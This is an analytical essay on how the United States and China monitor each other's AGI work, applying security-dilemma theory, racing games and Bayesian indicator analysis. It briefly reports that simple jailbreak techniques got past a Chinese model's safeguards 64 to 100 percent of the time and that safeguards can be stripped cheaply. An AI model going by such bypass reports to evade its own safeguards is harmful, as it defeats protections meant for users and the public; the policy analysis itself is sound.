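# Mutual Surveillance of AGI Programs and the US-China Security Dilemma

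## Who watches whom, and for what

The United States and China each collect and analyze information about the other's work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Intelligence services do part of this in secret, but much of it happens openly. Government laboratories test the rival's published models, and scholars read its budgets, research papers and speeches. Both sides want to know how capable the other's systems are and what harm they could do. They also look for signs of a concentrated national effort to build machines that can do almost any mental work a person can.

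It is unclear whether this mutual surveillance makes the two countries safer or more afraid. A government that can see its rival has no AGI program has less reason to start one. But a data center looks much the same whether its builders want safety, profit or dominance, and if one country mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to win, that can set off what scholars of international politics call a security dilemma. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, a wire story from September 2026, described two countries that each see the other as the problem. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, published the same week, analysts warned that the race risks driving humanity "off a cliff".

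### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks" as AGI. An analyst using that definition could announce AGI's arrival well before one using the stricter definition. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, although since September 2026 the White House has used the word for AI in general.

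The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 is similarly ambiguous. It is usually translated as AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI". *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which drew on hundreds of Chinese documents, interpreted the phrase as a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human level, match it or exceed it. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) translated the phrase two ways in a single sentence about a project in Wuhan, as "General Artificial Intelligence" in the name of a platform and as "AGI" in the statement of the platform's purpose. An English reader who skips the Chinese characters would not know that both terms translate the same phrase.

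A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) are among the leaders in China. They all depend on compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. A crash program is a state-directed effort to reach one technical goal as fast as possible. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

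### Where the two countries stand

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American. The best Chinese models trail by some months, and most of them are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Estimates of the lag vary by evaluator. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, which Zhipu released in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and on cyber tasks about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Those ratings imply a lag of six months overall and four months on cyber tasks.

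Newspapers in Asia reported the gap in percent or points rather than in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in a state newspaper, put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Later that month the South Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported that Moonshot's newest model ranked fourth overall with the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model. The same two models can be both three points and half a year apart, though three points sounds much closer, because a score does not show how long a developer needs to gain the last few points.

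Cyber ability has caused the most alarm. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Zhipu's next model for Anthropic and found that it could build complete attacks on software without human help. Anthropic had first announced that ability in its own Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. Simple techniques got past the Chinese model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited the comparison in a joint report and concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. The size of the gap alone hardly supports that conclusion. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry reached that estimate by comparing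 the same model with the leading closed American models. The bigger change was that a model this strong was free to download, and a user could strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

Most such figures leave out the labs' unreleased models. CAISI's eight-month figure came from comparing publicly released models, but the leading American labs have stronger ones that they have not released. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders of critical software. A Chinese analyst who judged American ability that spring by the models on general sale would have underestimated it.

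### The American watchers

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July 2025 and reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, recommends that the government prioritize, collect and distribute "intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that "may have national security ...". It assigns this work jointly to the intelligence community (which includes the CIA and the National Security Agency), the National Security Council, the White House science office, CAISI and the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The recommendation mentions neither China nor AGI, and "foreign frontier AI projects" is broad enough to cover a commercial chatbot as well as a secret military laboratory.

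The plan also calls for the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to keep updating joint assessments of how far the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools, and to adjust American adoption accordingly. Reports about a rival's progress therefore bear directly on how quickly American forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI.

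CAISI works mostly in public. Its tasks under the Action Plan include checking Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and assessing the capabilities, security weaknesses and adoption of adversaries' AI systems. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models. In July 2026 it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which appeared a week after Moonshot launched that model. One test in the assessment measures whether a model given a known software flaw can turn it into a working attack.

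These are technical measurements, but officials do not always present them to the public that way. In 2025, NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced the center's first evaluation of DeepSeek. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". Such an announcement gives a reader in Beijing both a benchmark result and a statement of American attitude.

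Congress conducts its own investigations. In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner began investigating how American companies were using Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, held closed-door roundtables with agencies and researchers, and received classified briefings. Some of their findings are in a classified annex. The public findings also draw on a September advisory from three security agencies and on results Anthropic published that month about a Zhipu model. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its results call for some caution, but CAISI had already rated the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date.

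Think tanks supply much of the analysis that officials read. Some of it is quick commentary, such as *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview in which senior fellow Chris McGuire compared Moonshot's own claims about Kimi K3 with the American and British test. Other work looks further ahead, such as CNAS's recommendation that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. This tracking is partly preparation for action, because the same list of recommendations includes an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first.

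The fullest public argument that the United States monitors Chinese AI poorly comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its lead analyst on the subject, William Hannas, was formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues wrote that the United States lacked a "watchboard" for Chinese AI, and they proposed one. The idea comes from the intelligence practice of indications and warning, in which analysts choose in advance the events that would signal danger and then check for them continually. The group built a database and a prototype, starting with about 30 Chinese organizations that worked on machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces.

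By May 2025 the complaint was blunter. Hannas and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's success had shown Washington and its partners had no "reliable system" for following Chinese advances in AI. They are well-placed specialists, but they have long asked for more money for such work, and they support their judgment by citing CSET's own earlier research. They did not audit the intelligence agencies, whose classified holdings could be better than outsiders know. Still, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also noticed that many policymakers seemed completely off guard about DeepSeek, even though some open sources had already discussed the company's significance. If so, the information existed but too few people in government were reading it. CAISI's evaluations have since closed part of the gap by measuring how good models are after release, but they do not show what a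 developer will attempt next.

### The Chinese watchers

Chinese agencies publish far less about how they follow American AI. The main civilian service is the Ministry of State Security, which spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. Scholars at an affiliated think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), study American politics, strategy and technology for Chinese officials and publish some of their work in public journals. A CICIR article is therefore useful evidence of how people close to the security services argue in public, but weaker evidence of what the ministry tells the leadership in private.

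China also has a large system for gathering technical intelligence from open sources. Since the 1950s, state institutes have collected, translated and indexed foreign scientific literature for the country's laboratories and ministries. Hannas and colleagues trace the inspiration for this network to Qian Xuesen, the founder of Chinese rocket science, and judge that the United States understands Chinese technology far less well than Beijing understands foreign scientific trends. Even if they are right, China's advantage is in knowledge of science, and a Chinese official could read every American research paper without learning what an American president intends to do with the results.

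Chinese officials can turn to university centers such as Fudan University's Center for American Studies in Shanghai, where scholars follow American politics and foreign policy. American researchers also watch Fudan. The 2025 CSET study of Wuhan lists the university's new institute for embodied AI as evidence of where Chinese AGI research is heading.

Chinese state media pass expert readings of the United States to a wider public. The Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cited Chinese experts who held that anxiety about China was distorting American policy. Its evidence included President Trump's remark, reported by Reuters, that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. The White House web page for *America's AI Action Plan* similarly opens with the statement that the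 country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Analysts in Beijing can read such statements without espionage, but they still have to decide how much is policy and how much is salesmanship.

Companies learn about their rivals too. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy the models' abilities. This practice is known as distillation.

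### What is visible and what is hidden

The CSET study of Wuhan shows how much an outsider can learn from public sources. Hannas and colleagues used Chinese websites, city newspapers and an online map to find the street where two neighboring computing centers stand. They also followed one center's growth from 100 to 400 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) and traced the careers of the scientists who run a nearby institute. Trade records can reveal what companies want to hide. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarized data that pointed to $3 billion worth of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. The table lists the usual evidence on each side.

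| | What Americans can see of China | What Chinese can see of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Funding guides, company accounts and trade data; subsidies only in part | Federal budgets and company accounts; secret budgets only in outline |
| Buildings | Satellite images, maps and local news | Satellite images, permits and local news |
| Papers | Open publications, many in Chinese | Open publications, which a state network collects |
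| Model releases | Open weights, which testers can run themselves | Mostly closed models, which the main labs do not offer in China |
| Speeches and plans | Party and government documents, often vague | Speeches, hearings and strategies, often contradictory |
| Internal models | Little beyond leaks and espionage | Little beyond leaks and espionage |
| Leaders' intentions | Inference from words and actions | Inference from words and actions |
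| Secret military work | Fragments | Fragments |

The last three rows matter most for detecting a crash program, and better intelligence collection may not fill them. CNAS says AGI's emergence may not be a single event or observable from outside. Hannas and his co-authors conceded in 2022 that they might have missed a transformative development in a provincial laboratory, or one "hiding in plain sight".

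American testers know Chinese models well because Chinese companies release the weights publicly, but that access could shrink. The House Homeland Security Committee noted reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Chinese officials might do so for ordinary commercial reasons or to stop foreigners from copying the technology, but American analysts would then have less evidence to distinguish those motives from an attempt to hide a military lead.

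## The security dilemma and how it becomes a spiral

Suppose Beijing closed its best models to stop foreigners from copying them, and Washington, suspecting a hidden military program, sped up its own work. Beijing would then have a reason to speed up too, although neither government had wanted a race. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma. Herz wrote that groups with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbors then feel less safe and do the same, and because nobody ever feels entirely secure, the competition continues. The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. According to *‘To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place’* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield did not believe that leaders and diplomats could ever overcome their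 suspicion of one another.

Much later work builds on that of the American political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) points out that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but criminals, whereas states can seldom protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. Before the First World War, British ministers objected that Germany's new fleet could only be a weapon against Britain. They were right about the fleet, but they often forgot that the Royal Navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

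Leaders make the dilemma worse when they do not see how they look to other countries. A government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will treat a rival's objections as proof of guilt. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Someone reasoning this way could not tell a frightened Soviet Union from an aggressive one.

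### What makes the dilemma milder or worse

Jervis identified two variables: whether attack or defense has the advantage, and whether observers can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when a state can destroy its enemy's army and take its land more easily than it can hold its own. Waiting is then dangerous, so governments have to answer a rival's buildup quickly and on little evidence, and in a crisis each has a reason to strike first. Most European leaders believed they were in this position before 1914, because Bismarck's wars had been short, with limited losses. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but by then they had acted on the belief by raising military budgets and sending their armies toward each other. After the war, British and French leaders expected defense to have the advantage and were less alarmed by German arms.

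The second variable is whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. Forts are no use for invading, so a country that buys only forts shows its neighbors that it plans no attack. If it starts buying heavy mobile guns, its neighbors have warning. Most weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the interwar disarmament talks, thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at.

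Together the two variables give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive steps | Most dangerous: peaceful states have to act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can protect themselves without gravely endangering others |
| Observers can tell them apart | Peaceful states can recognize each other, but aggression can still succeed | Safest: peaceful states can protect themselves and show that they are peaceful |

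### Why firmness stops one rival and provokes another

In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two models of conflict. In the deterrence model, the rival is a greedy state, which wants gains at others' expense even when it is safe. It looks for weakness and takes a concession as an invitation to demand more, so firmness keeps the peace. In the spiral model, the rival is a security seeker, which wants only to be safe. It takes firmness as a threat and arms in response, and its opponent then takes the new arms as a threat.

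The same policy has opposite effects on the two kinds of state because they have different plans. A greedy state is considering an attack, and a stronger opponent makes that attack riskier, perhaps enough to prevent it. A security seeker was not planning to attack, so it sees only that it has become more vulnerable and that its opponent looks more likely to be greedy. Analysts have difficulty telling the two apart because both may respond to pressure by arming, the greedy state to keep its chance of expanding and the security seeker out of fear.

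Glaser (1997) argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation, because states that want only security can end up competing even when no one reasons badly. Glaser also allows for a state that is both greedy and insecure. Firmness may block such a state's expansion but also increase its fear, so neither the spiral model's advice nor the deterrence model's fits it well.

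The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how a security seeker can show that it isn't greedy. A promise is not enough, because a greedy state can easily make the same one. A gesture is informative when it requires a sacrifice that a greedy state would refuse to make, such as giving up weapons it would need for an attack. But a security seeker that gives up too much will be vulnerable if its rival turns out to be greedy.

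Governments have both underestimated and overestimated their rivals' aggression. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and Jervis judged that their policy would have suited a contented Germany but helped destroy Europe. By the 1970s many American officials thought fear explained a range of Soviet actions that they had earlier taken for aggression.

### A game of racing and holding back

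A simple game shows how much the outcome depends on what each side wants. Two countries each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and the rival's are symmetrical.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Better intelligence does not help, because each country prefers winning to mutual restraint and would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

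The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Here each country likes mutual restraint best and races only out of fear that the other will. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Then the expected payoffs are:

- Hold back: 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q*
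- Race: 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*

Holding back is the better choice only if 3*q* is greater than 1 + *q*, which means *q* must be greater than one half. Surveillance matters a great deal in this game because a report that lowers *q* from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the best choice.

Moderate doubts are enough to reach that threshold. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is greedy and will race regardless, and a 30 percent chance that a rival who only wants security will race out of fear. The chance that the rival holds back is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so the government races even though it believes its rival probably only wants security.

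Officials ranked outcomes like this long before game theory. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared the possible results of building railways toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both Britain and Russia built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum recommended building, and Jervis noticed that it left out the possibility that neither country would build.

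### Two models of an AGI race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". The paper accepts the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand the stakes and put survival first. Such an advantage would require a sudden jump in capability and some way around nuclear deterrence.

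Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers for the country that races from these assumptions. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, or to steal the results. If the developers lost control of a system that could defeat a superpower's military, their own country would be defenseless against it. Even if they kept control, a few people would have the means to overpower the country's political institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

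They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 each if both countries hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one country races, their table gives 0 to the racer and 2 to the country that holds back. Their text describes the reverse, and the game is a trust dilemma only if these two numbers are swapped. With that correction, if *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*q* for holding back and 1 + *q* for racing, so holding back is the better choice whenever *q* exceeds one in nine.

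That threshold is so low partly because the model makes falling behind only slightly worse than racing (0 against 1). If only the payoff for falling behind changes, from 0 to −10, the threshold rises to 11 in 19, or about 58 percent. Another example in the paper implies an even higher threshold. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it if it continues. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers equally disastrous. They accept that a government focused on survival would continue. By the same arithmetic, it would stop only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not go ahead.

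American officials had the same disagreement about how dangerous it would be to fall behind when they debated the hydrogen bomb. As Jervis recounts, opponents of a crash program thought the United States had a large enough safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), does not assume either game. In its model, exactly one of two identical countries will build AGI. Without knowing the other's choice, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*,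 which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a cost of *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and in a coordination game with the same structure as the stag hunt if the cost is larger. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost is 1. If it is 3, both can hold to the baseline, but the payoffs imply that this is worthwhile only if each puts the chance of the other's restraint above two thirds (the gain divided by the cost).

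Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint becomes easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away and if steady development earns more in the meantime than acceleration. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once, but the threat works only if each can detect the other's acceleration.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because both find that restraint can be stable if a race is dangerous enough. Katzke and Futerman assume that a race would be that dangerous. Abraham and colleagues also show that two governments that understand each other correctly will still accelerate if the prize is large enough. Their model cannot show how misunderstanding starts a race, because it gives both countries the same information and the same view of the risks.

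### How errors add up over time

An older model makes it easy to add errors. In the first half of the twentieth century Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, described arms races with a pair of equations. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, or here of effort on AGI, then:

- Change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- Change in *y* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

The reaction term *k* is how strongly each country responds to the other's level. The restraint term *a* is how strongly the burden of a country's own effort holds it back. The grievance term *g* covers every motive that does not depend on the rival's level, which for AI could include commercial demand.

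Suppose restraint and grievance are both 1 and reaction is 0.5. The two levels stop changing when *x* = 0.5*x* + 1, which gives a level of 2. If each country believes the other's level is 1.5 times what it really is, the condition becomes *x* = 0.75*x* + 1 and the level doubles to 4. If each believes the other's level is twice what it really is, the condition becomes *x* = *x* + 1, which has no solution, and both countries keep adding one unit per period without limit.

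The growth stops if even one country estimates accurately. If only the other doubles its estimate, that country's level settles at 4 and the accurate country's at 3, both higher than they need to be.

Jervis thought Richardson's theory was a good fit for the years before 1914, when countries raised their military budgets sharply in response to increases on the other side. Richardson warned that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations also show why parallel growth is weak evidence of a spiral. If *k* is zero, neither country is responding to the other, but rising commercial demand in both would still increase *g* and make the two programs grow side by side.

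### Does AGI fit the theory?

A race for AGI would fall into the most dangerous category in Jervis's table if a lead were decisive and outsiders could not tell civilian from military work. The race would be even harder to escape if neither country could verify that the other was holding back. Scholars dispute all three premises.

**A lead would be decisive.** This premise usually rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace until no rival can catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that even the possibility of such a lead could set off an intense security dilemma.

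The political scientist James Fearon makes the best case against the premise in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers. A country that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. To remove that danger, the attacker's first strike would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could test it in advance. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country.

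Fearon makes a strong argument about what AGI could do to a nuclear power, but fear alone can drive a spiral. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, writes that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. The generals of 1914 overestimated the advantage of attacking and acted on that belief. Mueller therefore advises a country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he notes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

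**Civilian and military work look alike.** In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that software for managing supply chains can also coordinate a swarm of drones. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical and both are spread throughout the economy.

Katzke and Futerman use an earlier version of Vaynman and Volpe's framework to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centers and would not yet be part of the economy. Their argument is weakened by the fact that companies also build enormous data centers to train commercial models. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could make military systems easier to identify by requiring them to use separate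 hardware or safety protocols. But this would not show what a company or government intended to do with a general-purpose model still in training.

**Neither side can verify restraint.** Inspectors who could check what a data center was doing might also learn military and commercial secrets, so governments have reason to keep them out. But in a stag hunt, imperfect verification is sufficient if it makes each country confident enough in the other's restraint to cooperate. In Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage proposes that countries account for most of their computing power and reduce the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level. The proposal relies on the limit to how many calculations a chip can do per second. Rendall and colleagues note, however, that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware,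 and counting chips would then reveal less.

Verification alone also does little good if either country is greedy. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government with proof that its rival is holding back knows it can win by racing.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race has fully begun. In public, at least, China does not obviously behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They take the American decision to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced either. They worry that China may feel compelled to start racing if talk of a race takes hold. In the stag hunt, such talk is enough to do harm because it lowers each government's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Once that estimate falls below the threshold, even a government that would rather hold back will race.

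## Why warning indicators misread defensive moves

Governments revise their estimates of a rival's restraint largely in response to indicators, the observable events that analysts treat as evidence of a hidden plan. A large chip purchase could be part of a secret drive for AGI, or it could come from a company that expects more customers. An analyst who does not know how common each case is may mistake an ordinary precaution for a crash program.

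### How an indicator list works

To make a list of warning indicators, analysts start from the plan they fear, work out what a rival would have to do to carry it out, and write down the steps that outsiders could observe. Collectors look for those steps and report what they find. Someone then has to decide how many sightings justify a warning.

Hannas and colleagues published a list of warning indicators for Chinese AI in 2022. It includes new buildings, concentrations of computing power, the recruitment of foreign specialists and the "disappearance" of significant researchers. It also includes AI safety research, which a government frightened of AI would want too. They called the list a first attempt and said they had no precedents to guide them. They also published a list of keywords that software searches for in news and journals to produce alerts. The keywords include "common sense" and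 "prisoner's dilemma", so a Chinese scholar who warned against an AI race could easily trigger an alert.

An indicator is useful only if it has diagnosticity, meaning that it appears more often when the suspected plan exists than when it does not. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described how CIA analysts tested a formula for this:

- New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

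The likelihood ratio measures diagnosticity. If foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is coming as when it is not, the ratio is 2, and a report of troops at the border doubles the odds of war.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is running a crash program, and that a very large chip order appears in 90 percent of crash programs and 45 percent of ordinary buildouts. The likelihood ratio for this indicator is again 2.

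| What the analyst has seen | Odds of a crash program | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One sighting | 2 to 19 | About 9.5% |
| Three sightings, treated as independent | 8 to 19 | About 30% |
| Three sightings that share one cause | About 2 to 19 | About 9.5% |

### Where the readings go wrong

An indicator that appears in 90 percent of crash programs is still weak evidence of one, because the base rate of crash programs is low. Among 2,000 programs with these proportions, 100 would be crash programs, and 90 of those would show the indicator. So would 855 of the 1,900 ordinary buildouts, which means fewer than one sighting in ten would come from a crash program. A single indicator would have to be 19 times as common in crash programs as in ordinary buildouts for a sighting to be equally likely to come from either.

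Nobody knows the true base rate for AGI crash programs, so analysts who agree about an indicator can still reach different conclusions. An analyst who starts at 30 percent instead of 5 percent arrives at 46 percent after the same sighting. Starting too low is also dangerous. Zlotnick points out that in 1962, an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba had a reason to doubt the refugees who reported seeing them.

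Analysts can easily count indicators with a common cause more than once. A new data center produces a chip order, a power contract and a construction site visible on satellite images. Once an analyst has seen one of these, the other two add almost no information, because they would follow whatever the data center is for. Zlotnick describes a related problem in which a large country threatens a small neighbor. After weeks of warnings and military alerts, an analyst already expects at least heavy pressure on the neighbor. Troop movements are then almost as likely without an invasion as with one, so a report of them hardly changes the odds of invasion.

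Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and organizes like one's own side, distorts estimates of how often an indicator appears in innocent cases. For example, American companies seldom restrict where their staff may travel, so an American analyst might guess that such limits would appear in only 9 percent of ordinary buildouts in China when the real figure was 45 percent. The likelihood ratio would then seem to be 10 instead of 2, and one sighting would seem to raise the probability from 5 to 34 percent.

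A government can also estimate the probability correctly and still overreact, because it bases its threshold for action on the worst case. If it thinks missing a crash program would be ten times as bad as responding to an imaginary one, it will act whenever the probability of a real one exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A single sighting is then enough to trigger a response, although about nine in ten such alarms will be false.

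Hannas and colleagues argue that even a small chance of an overwhelming Chinese advantage justifies scrutiny. This worst-case reasoning is sensible for surveillance, which costs little, but it is a poor rule for deciding to race, since the rival may respond with a real crash program, as in the spiral model. Hannas and colleagues also warn that hype about China could produce an unnecessary American crash program, citing the imagined "missile gap" with the Soviet Union as a precedent. They argue that accurate monitoring would make this mistake less likely.

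Many indicator lists record alarming signs but not their absence, even though an absence can be stronger evidence. In the example, 10 percent of crash programs lack the indicator, compared with 55 percent of ordinary buildouts. A thorough search that finds nothing therefore cuts the odds of a crash program by a factor of 5.5, whereas a sighting only doubles them. An analyst who looks for four independent indicators and finds three should put the probability of a crash program at about 7 percent. If nobody records the failed search, the estimate is 30 percent.

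Hannas and colleagues came close to this error when they looked for a successor to Xiamen University's AGI project, which had ended in 2011. They found suggestive papers, partnerships and staff but no "hot" AGI program, and concluded that this was "likely a distinction without a difference".

Collectors may also learn that alarming reports please their superiors. Suppose they report every real sighting, and in half of the remaining cases find something they can pass off as one. They will then file reports on 95 percent of crash programs and 72.5 percent of ordinary buildouts, so each report should raise the probability of a crash program only to about 6.5 percent. Headquarters will overreact if it still treats every report as a genuine sighting.

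*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles for CIA analysts on how people judge incomplete evidence. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends that analysts draw a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then identify which evidence favors one explanation over another. Dhami (2019) describes the method as a guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The table would quickly show that a chip order fits several explanations, but not how often ordinary companies place such orders, which is usually what the analyst most needs to know.

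### Signals and indices

Some evidence is harder to fake than other evidence. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or gesture whose meaning depends on convention, such as a promise or a diplomatic note, and a deceitful government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is something that observers believe a state could not easily produce unless it really had a particular capability or intention. Soviet leaders were sending signals in the summer of 1962 when they gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. The missile sites that American aircraft later photographed were an index.

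A minister's promise not to seek dominance in AI and a boast about winning are both signals. A data center's electricity use is an index, because nobody can run a giant training job without electricity, but it is an index of capability and only weak evidence of purpose. Jervis also warned that a government can manipulate an index once it knows others are watching it. A developer that knew analysts were measuring electricity use could spread its training over several sites.

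Public statements are also hard to interpret because they can cause a policy as well as reveal it. In 1962 President Kennedy warned Moscow several times against putting strategic missiles in Cuba, hoping to prevent the shipment. Zlotnick observes that an analyst who applied the formula mechanically would have counted those warnings as evidence that missiles were coming. Hannas and colleagues list published statements about an "AI arms race" as an indicator, but a Chinese article on that subject may only be a response to American speeches.

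### Operation RYAN

In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, kept a list of indicators of a surprise nuclear attack by NATO. The project was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In a secret speech in March 1981, KGB head Yuri Andropov told his officers that they now had to work to prevent such an attack. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that published the speech, notes that there was no evidence that NATO intended one.

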